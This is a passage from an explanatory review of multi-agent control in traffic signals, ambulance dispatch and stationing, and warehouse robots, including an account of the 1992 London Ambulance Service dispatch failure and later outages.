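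Overestimating a queue can do less harm than underestimating it. SURTRAC's designers corrected for underestimates by comparing the vehicle counts of two detectors on the same approach, but accepted overestimates because they only give the plan some spare time.

Unreliable links are a bigger communication problem than limited capacity. Fang and Sadeh consider bandwidth unlikely to be a problem except where a city lacks fibre-optic cable. Agencies complain instead about weak communication signals that lose or delay data. One learning method they review handles delay by having traffic signals use their neighbours' information from the previous step. When a link fails, a central controller loses both the data from that junction and the ability to command it, whereas a max-pressure signal needs only the queues on the streets around it.

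### Controllers and safety rules

Roadside signal controllers are another obstacle. Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* that signal hardware is designed to run timing plans, and call direct control of the phases on it an open problem. They connected a commercial controller to a traffic simulator and wrote software that translates an algorithm's choices into the industry's standard commands. The software rejects conflicting phases and ignores new choices until the last change is complete. If the controller stops responding, the software stops sending commands until another program or a person restarts it. The software added about a millisecond of delay, so computing speed was not the difficulty.

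Signals, like drivers who decline trips, may fail to carry out the joint action. A signal in the middle of a yellow light cannot switch on command, and one with old hardware may not be able to process the command. The first problem is easy to model by including the current phase and its timer in the state. The second may require new equipment. Fang and Sadeh note that agencies have already had to buy newer types of controller for adaptive control, and that some networks still contain outdated ones.

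Safety rules also restrict the controller's actions by requiring minimum greens, yellow and all-red periods, and enough time for pedestrians to cross. Standards differ between states and leave some values to the engineer's judgement. Fang and Sadeh cite a review in which only one of 160 papers on learned signals accounted for pedestrians. If the signal can change at any second, people also cannot know in advance how long their green will last. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason why the industry prefers to set whole cycles.

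*Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (Meess, Gerner and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for more than 100 signals in Ingolstadt that leaves the existing controllers in place. The usual controller has a shortest and a longest permitted green for each phase, and between them it ends the green when no more cars arrive. The learning agent may only narrow these limits. If traffic engineers allow 10 to 40 seconds and the agent chooses 15 to 30, a poor choice wastes some time but cannot produce an unsafe light. This restricts the joint actions the agent can choose, so the best policy within the limits may be worse than the best without them.

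Field trials need a lot of preparation even when the controller doesn't use learning. For *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm*, a team that included two American national laboratories had to build its own sensing, processing and control equipment before it could test one real-time algorithm on the street. When Fang and Sadeh wrote their review, they knew of no city that had deployed a signal controller trained by reinforcement learning. TRB's *Alleviating Traffic Congestion* lists \$200,000 of funding for their project with Econolite, which simulated an Ohio city in detail to bring deployment closer. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (2025) still lists phase timing, coordination along a corridor and real traffic conditions as open challenges.

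## Sending and stationing ambulances and fire engines

An ambulance control room is much like the single dispatcher with two cars. One service runs the vehicles, crews go where the control room sends them, and everyone wants help to arrive quickly. Researchers usually model the fleet as a team with the shared goal of a short response time, measured from when the service learns of an incident until the first crew arrives. The state lists the waiting calls and the position, destination and status of every vehicle. Most of this research concerns ambulances, but the same models apply to fire engines.

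### Which vehicle to send and where the others wait

A control room decides which vehicle to send to a call (dispatch) and where idle vehicles wait for the next one (stationing).

Most services follow a fixed rule of sending the nearest free vehicle. Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *On Algorithmic Decision Procedures in Emergency Response Systems*, learned from first responders that dispatchers typically send a vehicle within 5 to 10 seconds and can hardly ever tell from a call how serious the incident is.

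Sending the nearest ambulance doesn't always give the shortest average response time. Suppose ambulance A is four minutes from a caller and ambulance B is five minutes away. A is the only ambulance near a busy district, and without it the next caller there would wait eight minutes longer. If the chance of such a call before A returns is one in four, sending B adds one minute to the current response and saves two minutes of later waiting on average. Services would still send A, and Pettet, Baxter and colleagues (2022) report in *Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response* that services face legal constraints on not sending the nearest ambulance. Uncertainty about severity does not fully explain the rule, since the next caller's condition is just as unknown, but sending B would knowingly delay a patient who has already called to help one who may never call.

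In *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty*, Lin, Long and Nguyen (2026) study when to send a second ambulance to a cardiac arrest. Always sending two ambulances protects against one getting stuck in traffic, but leaves fewer for other patients. Their method learns travel times from past trips and sends a second ambulance only if, on an optimistic estimate, it could arrive before the first by a set margin. In tests with the Hong Kong Fire Services Department's records, the method balanced response time and vehicles used better than methods based on fixed regions or Google data.

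A learning program has more room to improve response times by choosing where ambulances wait than by choosing which one to send. Suppose two ambulances wait at kilometres 3 and 9 of a straight 12-kilometre road. Calls are equally likely anywhere, and an ambulance drives one kilometre a minute, so the average response takes 1.5 minutes. When the west ambulance leaves for a call, the average rises to 3.75 minutes. Moving the east ambulance to kilometre 6 lowers it to 3 minutes, and no patient has to wait longer so that another can be reached sooner.

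Stationing becomes a hard joint decision as the number of vehicles grows. When a call comes in, a service with 20 ambulances has at most 20 choices of which one to send. If it wants to rearrange all 20 among 30 stations with room for one each, it can choose from about 30 million different sets of stations to occupy. Counting which ambulance goes to which station would give $30!/10!$, or about $7.3 \times 10^{25}$, assignments, but the ambulances are interchangeable. Judging every set against many possible futures would take more than eight hours, even at a millisecond per set.

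### Splitting the city into regions

In the 2020 planner by Pettet and colleagues, each ambulance plans only its own moves, which leaves it 30 options. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the moves that look best so far. Each ambulance's plan also needs a model of what the others will do. One version assumes that they stay where they are, and another assumes that they follow a formula based on past call rates. Assuming that they stay put worked better in tests where the planner knew all future calls. Each ambulance then sends its ranked options to a central program, which resolves conflicts such as two ambulances choosing the same station.

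The test used 2,728 road accidents from January 2019 in Nashville, Tennessee, and 26 ambulances, the number the city actually had. With suitable settings, the planner made response times shorter on average and less variable than when ambulances did not move between stations.

In *Hierarchical Planning for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Smart and Connected Communities*, Pettet, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2021) moved part of the coordination back to the centre. Their method groups past incidents by location to divide the city into five to seven regions. An upper-level planner estimates waiting times and decides how many ambulances each region gets. A lower-level planner then runs a tree search within each region, ignoring the others. If 20 ambulances and 30 stations are split into five equal regions, each region has 360 possible assignments. Because the regions are searched separately, these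 add up to 1,800 instead of multiplying. The nearest ambulance still answers every call, even across a regional border.

In simulations where call rates shifted during the day, the hierarchy answered calls about 22 seconds sooner on average than ambulances with fixed stations. When breakdowns left three ambulances out of service at once, it was 82 seconds faster than fixed stations and 22 seconds faster than the regional planners without the upper level.

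The drawback was that each stationing decision took an average of 180 seconds to compute.

### Training replaces the search

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing* (Sivagnanam, Pettet and colleagues, 2024) keeps the two levels but replaces the search with trained neural networks.

Each region has its own network. Its inputs are the time each ambulance in the region would need to finish its current job and reach each station, and the expected rate of calls near each station. The network outputs a preference for every pair of ambulance and station, and a matching algorithm picks the assignment with the highest total preference. Because the network is a transformer, it can handle a changing number of ambulances.

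The upper-level network takes in each region's call rate and number of ambulances, and outputs the share of the fleet each region should have. Another algorithm then chooses which ambulances to move to minimise driving time. The network is hard to train on response times, because each one depends on a single ambulance in a single region and is weak evidence of how well the whole fleet is divided. Sivagnanam and colleagues therefore train it on the regional critics' estimates of future response times, weighted by each region's call rate.

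They tested the method on Nashville, with 36 stations and 26 ambulances, and on Seattle, where they assumed 25 ambulances because the real number was not public. For Nashville, they generated 60 artificial call histories from the pattern of real incidents, each covering 11 days and about 1,900 calls. They trained the networks on 50 of these and tested them on the other 10.

The networks took 0.22 seconds per decision, compared with about three minutes for the tree search. In the Nashville simulation, a new call arrives every 8.3 minutes on average. If calls arrive at random, there is a 30% chance of another one during a three-minute search, so the situation would often change before the search finished.

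The gain in response time was much smaller. Nashville's average response took about 4.8 minutes, and responses were 5 seconds faster with the networks than with the tree search when the city was divided into five regions, and 13 seconds faster with seven. In Seattle they were about 10 seconds faster. With six regions, the difference was not statistically significant for two of the three fleet sizes tested in each city. The clear advantage of training is therefore faster decisions, but training took up to 14 days for regions with nine or more stations and about one day for smaller regions.

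### Why one flat controller did worse

Sivagnanam and colleagues also trained a version that treated all of Nashville as a single region, with one network placing every ambulance and no upper level. Its average response time was 66 seconds, or nearly a quarter, longer than the hierarchy's.

This single-network version had enough information, and its best possible policy is at least as good as the hierarchy's, but training probably did not find it. With 26 ambulances and 36 stations, the single network has to produce 936 preferences, while a network for one of seven regions produces about 20. The single network also has to learn from each response time which of 26 placements helped, compared with about four for a regional network. Sivagnanam and colleagues searched for the best network design for each region, and a city-wide network with as much tuning might perform closer to the hierarchy.

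The hierarchy is also a form of central control, because one system can hold every ambulance's position and the two levels only organise its decision. The 66-second result therefore supports dividing up a central controller's problem, but not letting ambulances decide for themselves.

The earlier evidence against central planning is weaker. Pettet and colleagues report in their 2022 overview that response times were shorter when ambulances searched separately than under centralised planning, and that the hierarchical planner improved on both. However, the baseline in the 2020 tests sent the nearest ambulance and never moved idle ones. Those tests show that repositioning helps, but not that a central planner would reposition ambulances less well.

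A newer study reports better results for a single controller. In *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025) train one controller for a whole fleet. They compute the best decisions for a period in which every future call is known, then train a machine-learning model to set up an optimisation problem whose solution imitates those decisions without knowing the future. On San Francisco's 911 data, the method cut mean response time by up to 30% compared with current industry practice, while earlier methods in comparable settings achieved cuts of about 7% to 10%.

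Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's controller avoids the explosion of joint actions by making one assignment at a time. When a call comes in, it picks an ambulance, and when a crew finishes a job, it picks a place for that crew to wait. It never moves ambulances that are already waiting. It may also send an ambulance that isn't the nearest, so services that must send the nearest unit may not get the full gain. The result shows that a single controller can do well if its decisions are small enough, but they did not compare their method with the hierarchy, so the result does not overturn the finding from Nashville.

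### What the control room does not know

All these planners receive a more complete picture in simulation than a control room has.

The control room learns of an incident only when someone reports it. Pettet and colleagues combined reports from the navigation app Waze with traffic and weather data, and detected more than 40% of incidents in Nashville earlier than traditional reporting did. In a disaster, emergency calls may fail. *Coordinating Disaster Emergency Response with Heuristic Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes how many 911 calls did not get through when Hurricane Harvey flooded parts of Houston in 2017. Victims posted their addresses on social media, while volunteers with boats stood idle because nobody knew where to send them. The paper models the rescue as a partially observable problem, since the volunteers have to search for victims.

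An incident's severity is usually unknown until a crew arrives, and the hierarchical planners avoid the issue by treating all incidents alike. They also assume a fixed time at the scene. In Sivagnanam and colleagues' simulator, a crew spends 20 minutes with each patient and then drives to the nearest hospital, so the program can calculate when every busy ambulance will be free, which a real control room cannot do. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer point out that at dispatch, nobody knows where future incidents will happen, how long each one will take or where the crew will drop off the patient.

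Suppose the program expects an ambulance to be free in ten minutes and leaves its district uncovered until then. If the crew has to queue at the hospital for another 40 minutes to hand over the patient, the district is uncovered for 50 minutes. Sivagnanam and colleagues tested their networks with random errors of up to about 20% in travel times and call rates, and response times hardly rose. But a queue at one hospital causes much larger errors and delays several ambulances at once.

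The state in these models includes whether a crew is busy, but not whether it is tired or near the end of its shift. This matters because repositioning adds driving. In some of the 2020 tests, ambulances drove two to four miles on average each time the planner rearranged them. Pettet and colleagues included a distance penalty in their planner's reward, and the size of the penalty strongly affected how far the ambulances drove. Sivagnanam and colleagues' reward depends only on response time.

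The control room may also lack data on neighbouring services' vehicles, so it may send an ambulance that is nine minutes away when a free one is three minutes away across a county line. Pettet and colleagues (2022) note that emergency response involves several agencies with their own objectives and often incomplete information. Like rival ride-hailing companies, such services don't pool their information or share a reward.

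### Planning when the radio fails

Storms and earthquakes can cut the links between a control room and its crews just when calls surge. *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (2020) advises cities to plan for this and describes decentralised planning with local information as promising. The planner in which each ambulance runs its own search was designed partly for such failures, and the search could run on the laptops that most modern ambulances carry.

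However, none of the reported experiments cut the link. The planner needs its central program to settle clashes, and without it two ambulances could drive to the same station and leave another empty. The formula based on past call rates would be a better fallback, because every ambulance could calculate the same list of stations to fill. But the method assigns ambulances to stations by current distance, so each crew would still need to know where the others are. A fixed rule, such as returning to an assigned station whenever contact is lost, needs no messages and cannot cause a clash if every ambulance has its own station.

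Pettet and colleagues (2021) argue instead that on ordinary days, ambulances in cities typically have reliable networks, so a method that ignores available information is unsuitable there. Their failure test covered broken-down ambulances, and the planner knew which ones had failed. The test therefore shows how well the hierarchy performs with fewer vehicles, but not with missing messages.

### Traffic signals that make way

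Better stationing shortens the drive to a patient, but traffic can lengthen it. Su (2025) reports in *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* that New York City's average response time for medical emergencies rose from 7.89 minutes in 2014 to 14.27 minutes in 2024, and that longer travel times account for more than half of the increase across all types of emergency.

*EMVLight*, by Su, Zhong and colleagues (2022), addresses travel time by choosing an ambulance's route and setting the traffic signals at the same time. The two decisions affect each other, because the signals change the traffic and the traffic changes which route is fastest. The ambulance service directs the vehicle, but the traffic department usually controls the lights.

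Each junction is an agent that picks one of eight phases every five seconds. It observes the number of vehicles in its incoming and outgoing lanes, the ambulance's distance if it is approaching, the estimated travel time from the junction to the destination, and the next junction on the best route. It also receives its neighbours' observations and latest action probabilities. Su and colleagues ruled out giving every junction the whole network's state because of communication delays and the difficulty of scaling up.

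The route needs only local updates once the ambulance is under way. Before it leaves, a program calculates the travel time from every junction to the destination. Each junction $i$ then keeps updating its own estimate $E_i$ from those of its neighbours $j$:

$$E_i = \min_j \bigl(T_{ij} + E_j\bigr),$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the present travel time along the street between them. Suppose the street east takes 40 seconds and leads to a junction 100 seconds from the destination, while the street north takes 30 seconds and leads to one 120 seconds away. The ambulance should go east, which takes 140 seconds in total instead of 150. If the street east slows to 60 seconds, the total rises to 160 and the route switches to north. News of a jam further away spreads by one junction per update, so a distant junction may learn of it too late.

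The signals are trained to clear a lane for the ambulance in advance. Suppose a two-lane street holds 40 cars and its shoulder has room for another eight. One lane can be emptied only if all the cars fit in the other lane and on the shoulder, so the street can have at most 28 cars on it. During training, the second junction ahead of the ambulance is therefore rewarded for keeping cars off the street the ambulance is about to enter. The junction directly ahead is penalised for every step the ambulance takes to reach it, and all the others learn to even out traffic density, an idea related to max-pressure control.

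Su and colleagues simulated one ambulance trip across each network. The table gives average travel times in seconds and compares EMVLight with whichever of ten combinations of routing and signal control did best on each measure. All ten combinations extended green lights for the ambulance.

| Network | Ambulance, best rival | Ambulance, EMVLight | All vehicles, best rival | All vehicles, EMVLight |
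|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, 48 junctions | 501 | 293 | 855 | 782 |
| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 320 | 195 | 366 | 331 |

EMVLight cut the ambulance's travel time by about 40% on both networks, and other drivers' trips were also faster. Much of the gain depends on drivers pulling over. On an artificial grid, EMVLight's lead over the best rival was about 12% when no street had a shoulder and about twice that when some did. In Hangzhou, removing the special reward for the junction after next raised the ambulance's time from 195 to 312 seconds. The simulations assume that drivers clear a lane whenever there is space and that the signals always receive the ambulance's location.

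To use such a system, the two agencies would have to share live data with each other. The traffic signals would have to receive the ambulance's position and destination. The traffic department would need working detectors along the route, and it would have to send travel times to the crew soon enough for them to change the route.

The agencies would also have to agree on a common reward. Su and colleagues chose the weights themselves and gave the ambulance's passage priority over other traffic, but for the junction that clears the street ahead, they weighted that task and general traffic equally. A traffic department might choose a lower weight for the ambulance than the ambulance service would, especially if several ambulances cross the city at once. An incorrect ambulance position could also make the signals clear the wrong street while the ambulance waited in traffic on another.

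## The London ambulance dispatch failure of 1992

On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service (LAS) began using a central dispatch system that chose most ambulances automatically. The service abandoned the system the next afternoon. The software followed fixed rules rather than a learned policy, but like the planners in modern stationing research, it relied on a complete and current picture of the fleet. An independent team investigated the failure for South West Thames Regional Health Authority, which managed the LAS, and reported its findings in *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

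### From paper forms to automatic dispatch

The London Ambulance Service (LAS) covered about 600 square miles with 305 emergency ambulances and received 1,300 to 1,600 emergency calls a day. Under the old system, a call taker wrote the details on a form and looked up the location in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the form to a colleague, who looked for duplicates and passed it to the allocator for one of three divisions of the city. The allocator chose an ambulance from the positions and statuses that crews had reported by radio, and a dispatcher telephoned its station or had a radio operator contact the crew. The national standard allowed three minutes for all of this.

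The new system could in principle send an ambulance in less than a minute. The call taker typed in the details, and a computerised gazetteer found the location. Tracking equipment reported every ambulance's position, and crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a data terminal. The software then proposed the nearest free ambulance. If it could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker could send it directly, and a human allocator handled only the remaining calls. The software searched all of London instead of one division, and the control room kept no paper records.

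The dispatch system was a central controller that used its own records as the full state. The London Ambulance Service (LAS) introduced parts of the system in stages during the first nine months of 1992, and these trials exposed faults in everything the design relied on.

| Part of the system | What it had to provide | Faults during the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle tracking | The correct position of every ambulance | Radio blackspots, faulty equipment, and a formula error that missed every 53rd vehicle |
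| Data terminals | The correct status of every crew | Missing reports, because of poor training, failed transmissions or alleged misuse |
| Radio channels | Prompt delivery of every message | Overload, especially when crews changed shift |
| Crews | Use of the ambulance that the software had assigned | Departures in a different ambulance |
| Allocation software | The nearest free ambulance | Bugs that sometimes made it miss the nearest one |

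During the trials, allocators still had paper records and could correct statuses or override the software's choice.

### How the errors spread on 26 and 27 October

At 7 am on 26 October, the LAS switched to using only the ambulances that the software proposed. It also rearranged the control room, stopped using paper, merged the three divisions, and separated the allocators from both the radio operators and the staff who corrected errors. At first there were few calls, and staff could deal with the mistakes. As more calls came in, wrong ambulance positions and statuses built up, and allocators were less able to spot them.

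A single wrong status can slow the response to a call. Suppose a crew leaving a hospital presses the "free" button in a radio blackspot, so the software still lists the ambulance as busy. When someone calls from the next street, the software proposes an ambulance eight minutes away, and the call taker accepts it because eight minutes is within the limit. If longer trips like this add ten minutes to jobs that normally take 50, the service needs six ambulances to do the work of five.

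The error can also last, because the software assigns no new jobs to an ambulance it lists as busy. If 2% of the reports that a crew is free were lost on a day with 1,500 jobs, 30 ambulances, or about a tenth of the fleet, would go unused until someone corrected their records.

On the day, the software sent several ambulances to some incidents and overlooked closer ones for others. As its list of free ambulances shrank, it proposed ones further away and took longer to calculate their travel times. Allocators had to check whether each proposed ambulance was available. Selecting an ambulance on the screen stopped anyone else from sending it, so these checks left fewer ambulances to send.

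The system also produced an exception message whenever something went wrong, such as a crew taking a different vehicle. Unanswered messages generated more messages, and the growing queue slowed the system down. Calls that already had an ambulance went back on the waiting list if the crew's status reports were incomplete. New entries arrived so fast that older ones scrolled off the top of the screen and were easy to miss. At one point, someone cleared the message queue to speed up the system, which probably left more callers without an ambulance.

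Crews grew frustrated with the wrong assignments and with the reactions of people who had waited too long. Some may then have pressed the buttons in the wrong order or taken a different ambulance, adding errors. The LAS had also told crews to use voice radio as little as possible. This let more data messages through, but crews and control staff could no longer correct a wrong assignment by talking to each other.

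Meanwhile, callers rang back to ask where their ambulance was, and there were too few call takers to answer them. On 26 October, the average ringing time before a call was answered peaked at about ten minutes. On both days, the share of ambulances that arrived within 15 minutes was well below the October average.

The health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament on 28 October that there had been "a dramatic increase in calls" (Hansard, 1992). The inquiry team found that neither day of the failure was exceptionally busy. The LAS carried fewer emergency patients than on an average October day, and the number of calls was only 6% above average after adjusting for repeat calls. The failure therefore caused most of the increase in calls. The following February, Bottomley told Parliament that her earlier explanation was "not strictly accurate" (Hansard, 1993).

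### The crash on 4 November

On the afternoon of 27 October, the LAS returned to the partly manual method it had used before the launch. Call takers still typed in the details, but the system printed them out, and staff contacted the nearest ambulance station, which could choose which ambulance to send. This worked reasonably well for a week.

Shortly after 2 am on 4 November, the system slowed and then locked up. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used a little of the file server's memory each time the system sent out an ambulance and never released it. The memory had now run out. Restarting the workstations did not help, and staff could no longer print calls or send ambulances through the computer.

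A second server should have taken over, but the software company had set up this fallback only for the paperless system. The LAS was using a version with printers, which it had added as a stopgap when the full system missed its original January deadline, and nobody had tested a server failure on that version. Staff checked the voice recordings for missing calls, then went back to paper, telephone and radio. Few calls come in at that hour, so the disruption was small.

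This crash would have happened even if every ambulance's position and status had been correct, because the file server was a single point of failure and would still have run out of memory.

### How much the bad information explains

South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team traced the failure to decisions made well before the launch. Managers wanted the whole system running by 8 January 1992, less than a year after their staff had finished specifying it. The consultants Arthur Andersen had advised allowing 19 months for a ready-made system and significantly more for a new one. The LAS awarded the software contract to a small company with no experience of similar systems, as part of a bid about £700,000 cheaper than the next.

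Managers were under pressure to improve a poor service. Ambulances were supposed to reach 95% of calls within 14 minutes, but in October 1992 Bottomley said that only 64% did so in London, compared with 97.4% in Greater Manchester.

The LAS never tested the complete system under a full load. The system launched with 81 known faults, including two classed as serious enough to make it unusable in service. One of these two made the software misread status reports from the ambulances. Much of the staff's training took place so long before the launch that they had forgotten some of it, and control staff and crews had trained separately. Many expected the system to fail. Managers repeatedly accused crews of deliberately misusing the system, but the inquiry team found no direct evidence of this and thought it could have been at most one of many causes.

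Several of these causes did harm partly by degrading the information the software received. Poor training led to missed button presses, and the LAS had never calculated whether its radio channels could carry the extra messages. The inquiry team believed that most of the bad allocations happened because the software had the wrong position or status for a better-placed ambulance, and that errors in the allocation program caused some of the rest.

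Bad information explains most of the wrong choices on 26 October, and the loss of human correction helps explain why they multiplied and the service collapsed. The inquiry team found that the computer system worked the same way before and during the failure, and months of trials had already produced wrong positions and missing statuses. But the way people worked with it had changed, especially their ability to notice and correct errors. The inquiry team listed eight such changes, all made at once, so we cannot tell which mattered most by comparing that day with earlier weeks.

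The software treated every record as correct, like the ambulance crew in the earlier example that trusts a faulty radio and does worse than it would with no radio. A dispatcher designed for partial information would estimate how likely each record is to be right. If a job normally takes 50 minutes, an ambulance listed as busy for three hours may well be free, and someone could call the crew to check. The inquiry team expected vehicle tracking in a city like London always to produce occasional errors, and it argued that the software should be able to cope with them.

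The team saw little wrong with the overall concept of automatic dispatch and recommended building a new system in phases over up to four years. At first, people would choose the ambulances using positions and statuses from the computer, and would send them over an open radio channel in case a closer crew was about to become free. Later, the software would suggest ambulances but not assign them. The team also doubted that running all of London as one area had proven benefits, because human operators probably could not oversee more than one division.

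### The reported deaths

Press reports suggested that the breakdown on 26 and 27 October might have led to 20 deaths, and the National Union of Public Employees said the computer had directly led to patients dying. One MP told Parliament about a woman who had a heart attack, waited 45 minutes for an ambulance and died after her husband drove her to hospital.

The inquiry team replied that only coroners' courts could determine whether a delay had caused a death. Those courts had considered 26 cases involving the LAS since November 1991 and had not blamed the service in any of them. Bottomley repeated this in Parliament in February 1993 and called the claims about lost lives "irresponsible scaremongering". An MP from her own party answered that three of his constituents had died after unacceptably long waits.

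Anderson (1998) still wrote in *Safety failure* that the failure "is believed to have led to the loss of about 20 lives". No official finding supports that number. However, the coroners' verdicts do not prove that delays never contributed to a death, and the inquiry team accepted that the LAS had often responded too slowly over the years.

### Six hours on paper in 2017

The LAS later adopted a different dispatch system, which failed at 00:30 on New Year's Day 2017. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) traces the failure to a software upgrade 18 months earlier, which had stopped the database from emptying its recycle bin properly. Under heavy use, the process that managed the bin took up all the system's resources. The November 1992 failure also came from a small fault that built up unnoticed until it stopped the whole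 system.

Staff switched to paper and used a card index to assess patients by the same rules as the software. This was much slower. The LAS normally receives 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 am, about two a minute, but on New Year's Day it regularly gets more than 2,500, about seven a minute. The paper system could not handle that many calls. Neighbouring ambulance services were also busy and could give only limited help, so the LAS had some calls redirected automatically to other emergency services, which answered 494 of them.

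The computer was available again within 90 minutes, but staff then had to enter the paper records while calls kept coming in. Full recovery took another four hours, so the control room worked on paper for about six hours.

One patient who died that night may have received treatment late because of the number of calls and the manual system. The call handler stayed on the line and raised the call's priority when the patient's condition suddenly worsened. An ambulance then arrived in 12 minutes, but the patient had died. The LAS declined to comment before the inquest on the effect of the delay.

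The paper fallback was adequate for an ordinary night but not for three times as many calls. On 26 April 2017, the LAS switched to paper overnight for planned maintenance and, after an upgrade failed, kept using it until 13:30 the next day, with no measurable delays in answering calls or sending ambulances. The service had also had ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016, and nobody reported any significant effects from eight of them.

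### What a paper fallback needs

SECAmb is the ambulance service for Kent, Surrey and Sussex. Under its *CAD Outage Paper Working Procedure* (2023), laptops in each control room keep a live list of current calls, which staff print and work from if the main system fails. In 1992, by contrast, the LAS had to check its voice recordings to find out whether it had lost any calls.

Call takers then write each new call on a card. A runner takes it to a "gate keeper", who checks that it includes the address, telephone number and other essentials, and a second runner takes it to the dispatcher. For the most urgent calls, the call taker holds up a purple card so that a runner collects the details before the call ends. Dispatchers give crews their jobs by radio, and crews report by radio when they set off, arrive, reach hospital and become free. This restores the voice contact that the LAS had reduced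 in October 1992, and gives control room staff a second chance to notice a wrong status.

Under this procedure, volunteer responders have to stand down, and dispatchers cannot manage ambulances from a different control room. Staff need practice, so SECAmb trains new staff in paper working and requires annual refresher training.

Training is easy to neglect. In August 2024, a contractor in Washington, DC, accidentally sent a software change to every device instead of a few test devices, according to FOX 5 DC's *DC addresses problems with 911 call center response following outage*. The change brought down the city's dispatch system, and staff switched to working manually. Yet many employees interviewed for DC Office of the Inspector General's *OUC's Risk Mitigation Infrastructure* (2026) were unsure whether their emergency call centre had a plan for continuing operations in an emergency. The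 centre replied that all staff had since taken part in exercises.

Staff also need to practise using automatic backups. When the platform that routes Britain's emergency calls failed on 25 June 2023, the telephone company BT took so long to activate its backup that no emergency calls got through for 1 hour and 19 minutes. The UK government's *Public Emergency Call Service disruption, Sunday 25 June 2023* (2024) attributes the delay to a largely overcomplicated activation procedure. The backup then ran for about eight hours with reduced functions, and operators had to ask callers for their exact locations. During the incident, 9,641 callers could not get through, although the emergency services had no confirmed reports of serious harm.

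A failure in Baltimore on 24 June 2025 was harder to notice because part of the system still seemed to work. Police had restrained Dontae Melton, a man who appeared to be in a mental health crisis, and asked their dispatchers for an ambulance at 9:48 pm. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Report Concerning the Police-Involved Death in Baltimore City on June 24, 2025* (2026), the dispatchers told the officers they had sent the request. The fire department never received that request or the four that followed, because the city's dispatch system had malfunctioned. After almost 40 minutes, the officers drove Melton to hospital, where doctors pronounced him dead several hours later.

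The medical examiner attributed his death to a combination of drugs, overheating and restraint. The investigation covered only whether the officers had committed a crime, so it did not determine whether an earlier ambulance would have saved him. The mayor said heat had brought the system down, according to CBS News' *Emergency dispatch system impacted by heat in Baltimore during in-custody death*. Under SECAmb's paper procedure, a crew radios in when it sets off for a job, so the dispatcher has a reason to call again if no report comes.

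## Robots in a single warehouse

A warehouse operator has fewer unknowns than an ambulance service. One company owns the building and every robot in it, so the robots can share a reward and all follow the company's instructions. The company has an exact map of the floor, tracks each robot and can run its own radio network.

Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 facilities. On some floors, the robots drive under shelving units called pods and carry them to workstations, while on others they carry single packages to the right chute. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, describes each floor as a network of locations, and each robot by its location, heading, goal and whether it is carrying a load. A central coordinator issues the tasks. A controller with this information for every robot, the pods and the waiting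 orders has nearly the full state, so the problem is close to an MMDP.

### Two robots in a corridor

Moving many robots to their goals without collisions is called multi-agent path finding. *42+ Flavors of Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zahrádka, Kulich and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic version, in which identical robots move between discrete locations in perfectly synchronised steps. In any step, two robots may not enter the same location or swap places.

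Suppose a corridor is seven cells long and one robot wide, with closed ends and a side bay off cell 2. Robot A starts in cell 1 and has to reach cell 7, while robot B starts in cell 7 and has to reach cell 1. If both drive straight ahead, they are in cells 3 and 5 after two steps. If A then enters cell 4, the robots are deadlocked, because each needs the other's cell to move forward.

Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, lists the four conditions for a deadlock that computer scientists first formalised in 1971. Only one robot can hold a cell at a time, each robot keeps its cell while it waits for another, nothing can take a cell away from a robot, and the robots wait for one another in a circle. Warehouses often prevent deadlocks by breaking one of these conditions, for example with one-way aisles or zones reserved for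 one robot, but such rules leave part of the floor unused.

A controller that observes the whole corridor can solve the problem without them. B drives straight through and arrives after six steps. A pulls into the bay at step 2, returns to cell 2 at step 6 as B leaves it, and reaches cell 7 at step 11.

Now suppose that each robot sees only two cells in either direction and backs up one cell whenever it meets another robot. The robots meet in cells 3 and 5, back up to cells 2 and 6, lose sight of each other and drive forward again. They can repeat this forever, which is called a livelock. Only one robot should give way, and it has to be A, because B can only back up into cell 7, which is A's goal.

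### Why planning is still hard with full information

If each robot can move in four directions or wait, four robots have 625 joint actions per step, and 100 robots have about $10^{70}$. *GRAND* (2025), a study of warehouse dispatch, cites Yu and LaValle (2013) on why optimal multi-robot path planning is intractable. Practical planners usually produce good plans that may not be optimal.

One common method, prioritised planning, finds a path for one robot at a time, and each new path has to avoid the earlier ones. The order can determine whether every robot gets a path. If A plans first in the corridor, it takes the straight route and leaves B with no path, but if B plans first, A's search finds the bay.

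*Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve these priorities. In one simulation, random priorities caused severe congestion by the hundredth planning step. When the learned policy replaced them at step 30, it cleared the congestion that had already formed. Some robots backed away from their goals, as robot A does when it pulls into the bay, so that others deeper in the jam could get out through a blocked aisle.

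Planners also have settings that engineers must tune. *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (2026), also from Amazon's robotics division, studies how robots get pods out of densely packed blocks. The robots can use travel lanes, which may become congested, or shuffle other pods out of the way, which takes longer. The best mix depends on the layout, number of robots and storage density, and changes with demand and congestion. No formula predicts throughput from the settings, so finding the best ones takes many slow simulations, which engineers may have to repeat for each floor. The paper instead proposes varying the settings slightly and measuring how throughput responds.

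### Central and local control on the same layouts

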